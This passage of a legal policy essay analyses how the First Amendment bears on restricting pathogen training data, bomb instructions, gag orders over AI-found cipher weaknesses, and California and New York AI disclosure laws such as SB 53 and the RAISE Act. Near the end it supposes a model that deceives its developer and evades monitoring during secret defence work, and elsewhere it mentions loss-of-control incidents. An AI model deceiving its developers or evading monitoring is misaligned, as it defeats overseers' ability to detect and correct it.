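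An American author would have an easier route into court. In *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), a case about permits for newspaper racks, the Supreme Court let a publisher challenge a licensing law without applying for a licence, because the law gave officials too much discretion. The Dutch court's first ground would be hard to apply in an American case, since its reported reasons concern the scope of the export rules rather than freedom of expression. An American judge could agree that a paper has a practical goal and still hold that the government may not block its publication.

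Fouchier also pointed out that the European list omitted H7N9, another bird flu, which appeared in China in 2013 and had killed 43 people by that autumn. He estimated that hundreds of papers a year on the listed pathogens would need permits. In an American court applying strict scrutiny, a list that misses a new threat and covers much routine work would be a bad sign for the government.

### Restricting biological training data

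Some scientists now want limits on data because of what AI models can learn from it. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026), Bloomfield, Black and colleagues report that more than 100 researchers endorsed a call to prevent misuse of increasingly capable biological models. In a companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues sort pathogen data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels", with tighter controls at the higher ones. They worry most about data that could teach a model to predict or design a more transmissible virus.

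Most of this could be done without the data rule. The Supreme Court distinguished *Sorrell* from an earlier case about police records, in which it had found no First Amendment right to information that the government holds. A federal agency can therefore limit who downloads the riskiest files from its own database. It can also attach conditions to its grants. Since 2012, American funding agencies have reviewed proposals for dangerous experiments on listed pathogens, and they may refuse to pay for them. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Court held that the government may not use a grant to control what the recipient says outside the funded programme. A condition on the data that the grant paid for should still survive a First Amendment challenge. Journals and private databases can adopt the levels voluntarily.

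Epstein notes that the American policies on dangerous pathogen research cover only government-funded work. They don't apply to a company or foundation that pays for its own experiments and wants to post the results. That gap is the main reason to want a licence requirement, but the First Amendment also protects publishers most fully there.

The government would have some advantages if Congress wrote a narrow licence for publishing biological training data. Few laboratories produce this data, and nobody else has a copy before they release it, so a delay would keep it from people who might misuse it. Officials could also get better evidence than the flu board had. They could train one model with the dataset and another without it, then test what each can do. A large difference would be specific evidence that the data matters.

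The publisher's best reply would be that other scientists need the data to protect people. Judge Warren saw no reason why the public needed the technical details of a hydrogen bomb, but Fouchier wanted health officials to know which mutations to look for in infected birds so they could stamp out an outbreak quickly. Such data is most valuable during an epidemic, when its misuse would also be most frightening. A licensing office that took three months to answer would do real damage. I think a narrow law with a short deadline for licensing decisions and an exception for outbreaks would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving strict scrutiny.

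The same law would be much less likely to be upheld if it covered general training methods for AI models, because most uses of those methods are harmless and rivals often find them independently.

### The rule on bulk personal data

The Justice Department rule *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), which took effect in April 2025, already prohibits or restricts transactions that would give foreign adversaries large amounts of sensitive data about Americans, such as genetic or health records. *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, the University of Colorado Anschutz's guide for its researchers, lists the countries as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. An American company may still sell the same records to a French buyer if the contract forbids passing them on to those countries. The rule also doesn't cover personal data that is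 already lawfully public, for instance in an open repository.

The department acted under the emergency powers act, so it had to respect the Berman Amendment, which exempts information and informational materials. The rule's exemption uses nearly the same words, but eCFR's *Information or informational materials* defines them to cover only "expressive material" and exclude data that is "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive". Under that definition, most scientific datasets would get no protection, and model weights almost certainly wouldn't either.

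Congress did not put the word "expressive" in the amendment. The department can point out that the examples Congress gave, such as films and artworks, are all expressive. A challenger can answer that the text begins with "information", and that judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute. A judge would probably accept the department's definition for hospital records sold to a Chinese company, but would find it harder to accept for a virus dataset that a scientist wanted to publish.

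The personal data rule would probably survive a First Amendment challenge too. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court accepted almost the same worry, that China would exploit Americans' personal data. But the rule protects the people the data describes, and a dataset of virus mutations doesn't describe people. The rule would therefore be a poor precedent for restricting the publication of such datasets.

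### Bomb recipes and bad intentions

Congress has already considered banning dangerous instructions. Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) reports that within hours of the April 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb. The Senate voted to make it a crime to distribute such information intending or knowing that it would be used for a crime. House and Senate negotiators dropped the provision and asked the Justice Department for a study instead.

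The department reported in 1997 that bomb recipes were easy to find and had probably helped some criminals. Even so, it thought the First Amendment would put "substantial constraints" on any indiscriminate ban. The government generally may not punish people for spreading truthful information that they obtained lawfully, even if the information would be dangerous in use. Congress passed a narrower version in 1999, as section 842(p) of the federal criminal code. It is now a crime, with a maximum sentence of 20 years, to teach people how to make or use an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information about it, if the person

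- intends that someone use the information for a federal crime of violence, or
- knows that a particular recipient intends to use it that way.

The second condition replaced the Senate's looser wording about knowing that someone "will" use the information. Someone who writes a chemistry textbook may be fairly sure that some reader will misuse it one day, but doesn't know what any particular reader intends. The statute's definition of a weapon of mass destruction includes biological weapons, so it covers some of the information in the riskiest pathogen datasets, but a scientist who posts one in good faith commits no crime.

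Rodney Coronado, an animal-rights activist, challenged the statute in 2006 after he was indicted over a talk in San Diego. He had given it the day after an arson attack destroyed an apartment building there. Answering a question, he picked up a plastic juice container and described how he had made a fire bomb for an earlier attack. He argued that the law was so broad that it could cover a novelist. Miller upheld it in *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Indictment* because it punishes teaching only when the teacher specifically intends a violent crime, and he left the facts of the talk for trial. Although the law survived the challenge, the jury could not agree on a verdict, and Coronado later pleaded guilty.

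### The murder manual

*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* applied similar reasoning to a book. In March 1993 a contract killer, James Perry, murdered three people in Maryland, following many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual that Paladin published. The victims' families sued the company for aiding and abetting the murders. To get a ruling on the First Amendment before trial, Paladin conceded that it had intended to help criminals and knew that some would use the book to commit murder for hire.

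In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), Judge Luttig held for the Fourth Circuit that the First Amendment did not block a lawsuit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) protects people who advocate breaking the law, unless they mean to cause imminent lawbreaking and are likely to succeed. Luttig thought that rule did not apply to detailed instructions supplied to help someone commit a crime, and he relied on earlier cases about drug recipes sold by mail and a computer program for recording illegal bets. A publisher with that purpose could not avoid liability by selling to a wide audience.

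He also wrote that the First Amendment might bar a claim based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that a reader could misuse the information, because otherwise people who publish to large audiences could not safely publish useful facts. That exception would cover almost any developer who posts a training method, and no developer is likely to make the concession Paladin made. The case is also a less complete precedent than it looks, because it never reached a jury. According to IBPA's *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case*, the Supreme Court declined to hear it, Paladin's insurer settled, and the company withdrew the book.

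### Why intent and recipients are easier to defend

Section 842(p) also covers speech on a particular subject, but the prosecutor must also prove what the defendant wanted or knew, which juries routinely decide. A judge can treat the words as part of the crime they further, as in a fraud or conspiracy. Under the data rule, the government would instead have to predict what unknown readers will do with a whole category of papers. Section 842(p) punishes speech only after it occurs, so the presumption against prior restraint does not apply.

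A rule restricting who may receive data has some of the same advantages. The Supreme Court accepted a rule about recipients in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, and Judge Castel accepted another in Virgil Griffith's case. A scientist who may not send a dataset to a Chinese military laboratory can still publish a paper about it and share it with colleagues in Toronto. The government needs less evidence about each document, because the danger comes mainly from the recipient. The rulings on the International Criminal Court show that this justification works only if the recipient is dangerous.

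Neither kind of rule would cover a scientist who posts pathogen data on a public website for good reasons, the case that most worries supporters of the data rule. Officials might argue that the scientist knows a hostile laboratory will download the data. That is often true, but knowing that a download is likely is different from knowing what a particular recipient plans to do, and in 1997 the Justice Department told Congress to draw the line between the two. If a court accepted the officials' argument, the knowledge requirement would no longer protect anyone who publishes a dangerous fact.

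## How rules that forbid or require disclosure about a model would fare

The findings rule would be the hardest of the three sample rules to defend, because it bars people from publishing test results, which are plainly speech, until a federal agency agrees. By contrast, California already requires developers to publish some of what they know about their models' data and dangers, and New York will do so from January 2027. One developer has sued over a California law, arguing that the state may not force it to speak. National security deference does little to help the government in that kind of case.

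### A weakness in a cipher

Suppose a company's model finds a weakness in a cipher that protects bank payments. The company tells a federal agency, which orders it to say nothing in public. Suppose also that Congress has passed a statute allowing such orders, because no existing one clearly does. The company might want to publish any of the following:

- how the attack works, in enough detail for a skilled reader to carry it out
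- the bare fact that the cipher has a weakness
- a complaint that the agency has known for four months and has not warned the banks.

The government would have its strongest case against publishing the attack. It could name the cipher and the systems that rely on it, and perhaps demonstrate the attack to the judge. Morland's readers would have needed an industrial base to use his article on the hydrogen bomb, but someone who read about this attack might need only a computer. The Pentagon Papers test still requires harm that is nearly certain and nearly immediate, so the judge would want to know how much computing power the attack takes. Many published attacks reduce the computing power needed but remain impractical. In 2005 researchers led by Xiaoyun Wang announced a shortcut against SHA-1, a standard method of fingerprinting digital documents, and nobody publicly carried out a full attack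 until 2017. An order suppressing a result like Wang's should fail, but one suppressing a working attack on a cipher in daily use could well succeed, at least for a while.

The bare fact that the cipher has a weakness is harder to suppress. Naming the cipher tells attackers where to look, and a judge who shared Warren's worry about the French physicists might consider that a valuable hint. But an attacker would still have to find the weakness, which makes the harm indirect. The announcement also helps the people at risk, since engineers rarely replace a cipher they believe is sound. The company could say even less, as Anthropic and OpenAI did on 5 December when they disclosed weaknesses without naming the algorithms. An order forbidding such a vague statement would probably fail under any First Amendment test. But if the agency's experts had confirmed the weakness, the company would have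 learned of the confirmation from the government, and the ruling against Twitter suggests a court would let the agency keep it secret.

The complaint about the banks is the kind of speech that *Near* and the Pentagon Papers ruling protect most strongly. The agency might argue that its order is secret, like the FBI's letters to phone companies. But the FBI's gags keep suspects from learning about an investigation, and this order involves no suspect. In *Butterworth v. Smith*, the grand jury case, the Supreme Court also worried that officials could use a gag to silence people who knew of their misconduct. A judge could protect the technical secret and still let the company complain, much as Warren barred only the technical passages of Morland's article.

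The findings rule makes none of these distinctions. It could cover a single test score. It could also cover an outside tester's report that a model bought by the government failed a safety test, so an agency could use the rule to hide its own bad purchase. Congress would have a much better chance in court with a rule limited to working instructions for an attack.

### A delay with a date

Security researchers already accept delays in publishing. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An agency could order a similar delay, requiring the company to stay silent for a fixed period while officials warned the cipher's users. Officials who wanted more time would have to ask a court.

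An order delaying publication until a set date would be much easier to defend than an indefinite ban, partly because the time people need to switch ciphers would explain its length. The option of a delay would also weaken the case for a ban, because a delay is milder and might work as well.

Replacing a cipher takes far longer than patching a program. Officials would ask for repeated delays, and a series of short orders can last as long as a ban, as patent secrecy orders sometimes do. The judge should therefore ask at each renewal what officials have done with the time. If they had not told the banks to switch, the delay would not be protecting the banks. An agency that also breaks codes, as the NSA does, might prefer that foreigners keep using the weak cipher. A court could accept foreign intelligence as a strong interest, but that interest would justify silence for as long as the cipher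 stayed in use, so the agency could not defend the order as a short delay.

Even a short order can seriously harm a speaker. In August 2008 Boston's transit authority sued three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who planned to describe weaknesses in its fare cards at a hacking conference. A federal judge barred the talk for ten days, long enough for the conference to end. Another judge then let the order lapse, because the computer crime law the authority cited probably did not cover giving a talk. By then the organisers had handed out the students' slides, and the authority had put the students' more detailed confidential report in the public court file.

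### A company with an agreement and a researcher without one

If the company had signed a testing agreement that let officials review anything it published about cryptography, a court would probably enforce the clause, provided it was reasonable, as in *Snepp*.

A university cryptographer might find the same weakness a month later by asking the same model. Because she has not promised secrecy, the agency would have to meet the full Pentagon Papers test to stop her from publishing, and it would first have to find out about her. A statute could expose her to punishment, but it would have little effect on a mathematician in Zurich who found the same weakness.

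If she published, the company might still have to keep quiet, as *The Progressive* did after the hydrogen bomb reports were found on a library shelf. The people who understood the weakness best would then be unable to correct public mistakes about it. A judge applying strict scrutiny would lift the order because it would no longer keep anything secret, but a judge enforcing a contract might not.

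The agency could also order the company to stop its model from searching for such flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI have added safeguards of that kind on their own. The order would restrict a product more than a publication, and it would resemble the weight rule more than the findings rule.

### When the government makes a developer speak

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people say things. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that courts start from strict scrutiny for laws that do this, but relax it for commercial speech, such as advertising. Under the intermediate test from the *Central Hudson* case, a rule about commercial speech must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

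The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio disciplined a lawyer for advertising that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they could still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive this test, so litigants usually dispute whether it applies.

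The Supreme Court narrowed *Zauderer* in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required crisis pregnancy centers, which discourage abortion, to tell patients about state services that included abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has since used that opening several times. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated hate speech, racism and misinformation. The judges suggested a state could require a company to publish its existing policies, but thought this law forced companies to take positions on bitterly disputed subjects. In another 2024 case, the court blocked a requirement that online businesses report the risks their products posed to children, because it made the businesses "opine" on what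 was harmful.

Scientific warnings have had mixed results in court. The Ninth Circuit upheld a notice in phone shops that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines, but rejected warnings about cancer risks from a weedkiller and from a chemical in cooked food, because scientists disagreed about the danger. Sokhansanj and Arnold think judges, without saying so, worry more about disclosures that call a product harmful than about those that explain how it works. A dispute over California's climate laws fits that pattern. King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the court suspended a law requiring companies to report climate-related financial risks, but let an emissions reporting law go ahead during the appeal.

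### California's training-data law and xAI

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the summary must cover 12 topics, including the data's sources and approximate size, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models released since the start of 2022, including free ones. It has no general exemption for open-weight models.

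AB 2013 lets developers withhold very little. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* lists three exemptions, for systems used only for security, systems used only to fly aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal entity. According to Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, the statute has no exemption for trade secrets. The statute doesn't say how detailed the high-level summary it requires must be. This may help developers, since they can write in general terms and wait to see whether the state objects.

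Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued in federal court in California on 29 December 2025. It argued that the law compels speech, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets without payment. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help the public compare AI models. xAI claimed that the state's real aim was to root out bias in training data, but Bernal found that the statute does not mention bias, which came up only in a supporter's testimony.

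Bernal applied the intermediate test rather than *Zauderer*, the lightest one. He was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he noted that the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* only against misleading advertising. He thought it was too early to say whether the law demanded more than necessary. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". But he wrote that the company had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" once the evidence was in, so California's win was fairly narrow.

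xAI appealed, and Bernal paused the case in his own court. The Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, Popular AI reports, and the court had not ruled as of 28 November. The question is a good one, because California's argument that consumers want to compare products would justify demanding almost any fact about a model. The state's best answer is probably that *Zauderer* already limits it to facts, and forbids undue burdens.

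xAI's trade secret argument is weaker, though not hopeless. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that a company must have reasonably expected the information to stay confidential. The law helps xAI there by covering models released before it passed. But OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted summaries in general terms, and if California accepts them, xAI will struggle to show that a similar summary would give away anything valuable. xAI replied on appeal that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals which data to collect.

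A broad ruling for xAI could endanger other disclosure laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports California in the case, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low". The Knight Institute filed a brief supporting a relaxed test for laws that help accurate information about products reach the public (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). It also helped former officials challenge prepublication review. These positions are consistent if the First Amendment exists mainly to inform the public, but a company that thinks it exists mainly to protect speakers would object to both disclosure laws and prepublication review.

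### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's other law is closer to the subject of the findings rule. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before or when they release it, including as open weights, they must publish a report with basic facts such as its intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also

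- publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and follow it
- publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for each new model, including the results
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally.

All covered developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the same office within 15 days. They must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury.

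SB 53 gives developers much more room to withhold than AB 2013 does. They may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of SB 53, including the redaction clause. The governor signed the current version on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It differs from SB 53 in giving developers 72 hours to report an incident, requiring the largest to register with a state office and help fund it, and allowing fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with $1 million in California.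 The office may also consider adding publication requirements by regulation.

Neither law would be entirely safe from a First Amendment challenge. The duty to publish a framework resembles the duty to publish existing policies, which the *X Corp.* judges thought acceptable, because each developer chooses its own thresholds. Also, according to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily. The duty to summarize catastrophic risks is harder to defend because it makes a company give an opinion on how dangerous its own product is, much as the children's safety law did. The part about AI escaping human control is probably the most vulnerable, because that risk is a matter of public controversy, while the chance that a model will help make a nerve agent is a question for experts. Bernal's reasoning about consumers also fits catastrophic risks less well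 than it fits training data, because the people at risk may never use the model.

New York may find it easier to defend its disclosure law. A Ninth Circuit ruling for xAI would not bind federal courts in New York, which follow the Second Circuit. In 2001 the Second Circuit applied the lighter test to a Vermont law requiring labels on lamps that contain mercury, although the law did not address misleading advertising.

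### Why security deference does little for a state

California could point to SB 53's findings, which mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. A court would readily accept that preventing these is a compelling interest. But the extra deference in *Holder* and the TikTok case went to Congress and the President, who have intelligence agencies and responsibility for foreign affairs. A state legislature would get only the ordinary deference that judges give to reasonable predictions.

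Deference on national security would also not address the issue in xAI's challenge to AB 2013, which is whether a company must tell the public particular things about its product. xAI does not dispute that AI can be dangerous, and California does not defend the law as a security measure, so an intelligence officer's affidavit would not help the judges much. A security official would be more likely to testify for the developer, because details about a model's weaknesses can help attackers.

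Congress would have a somewhat stronger claim to deference if it required disclosure itself, especially to a security agency. A House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would instead have the Federal Trade Commission set rules on training-data disclosure, so its defenders would probably rely on consumer protection, as California does.

### Reports that only officials see

Under SB 53, the most sensitive information (incident reports and summaries of internal risks) goes to California's Office of Emergency Services and is exempt from the state's public records law. Sokhansanj calls provisions like these a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of trade secret claims, though they may undercut the goal of transparency. A confidential report also spares the company from criticising its own product in public, and officials can use it to respond to an emergency. For the same reasons,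 a federal duty to report cipher weaknesses to the NSA would be easier to defend than a duty to publish them.

A rule requiring disclosure can raise First Amendment problems even if the information stays confidential. The children's safety law required businesses to give their reports only to the attorney general, on request, and kept the reports out of public records, but the Ninth Circuit still applied strict scrutiny. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the state the names of their major donors, partly because the state rarely used the lists to investigate anyone. The state had also accidentally posted many of the confidential lists online.

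A state therefore needs to both use and protect the information it collects. SB 53 limits access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. A court would very probably uphold the duty to report that someone stole a model's weights and a person died as a result, because such a report states facts about an event. The quarterly summary of internal risks includes more opinion, so the duty to file it is more open to challenge, but a judge would still have better reasons to uphold that duty than a duty to publish the same text.

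### When one law says publish and another says withhold

Suppose the company with the cipher attack wants to release its model in California. If its framework treats code-breaking as a catastrophic risk, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of the test results when it releases the model. The findings rule would forbid that until a federal agency agreed. The company could redact the results to comply with federal law, and under the Constitution a valid federal rule overrides a conflicting state law. But SB 53 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a report that listed only the reassuring tests might mislead readers. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

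The conflict may also not arise, because both state laws count a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A mathematician who directs a model to study a cipher is overseeing the model.

Developers with federal contracts could face more conflict over disclosure in New York than in California. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal entity, but New York's RAISE Act has no such exception. If a model deceived its developer and evaded monitoring during secret work for a defence agency, in a way that seriously raised the risk of catastrophe, the developer would have 72 hours to tell a New York financial regulator. The redaction clause covers only published documents, so it would not help. Federal law would stop the developer from disclosing classified details, but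 if only a contract kept the details secret, it is less clear that New York's requirement would have to give way.

An informal request would protect the developer least. The NSA's 2026 request that companies pause their cryptography research was neither a law nor, as far as the public knows, a contract. If a company left a finding out of its published report at officials' request, it would have to argue that the redaction was necessary for national security, and the state attorney general could disagree and seek a penalty. The company might therefore ask the agency for a written order, which it could show to the attorney general or challenge in court.
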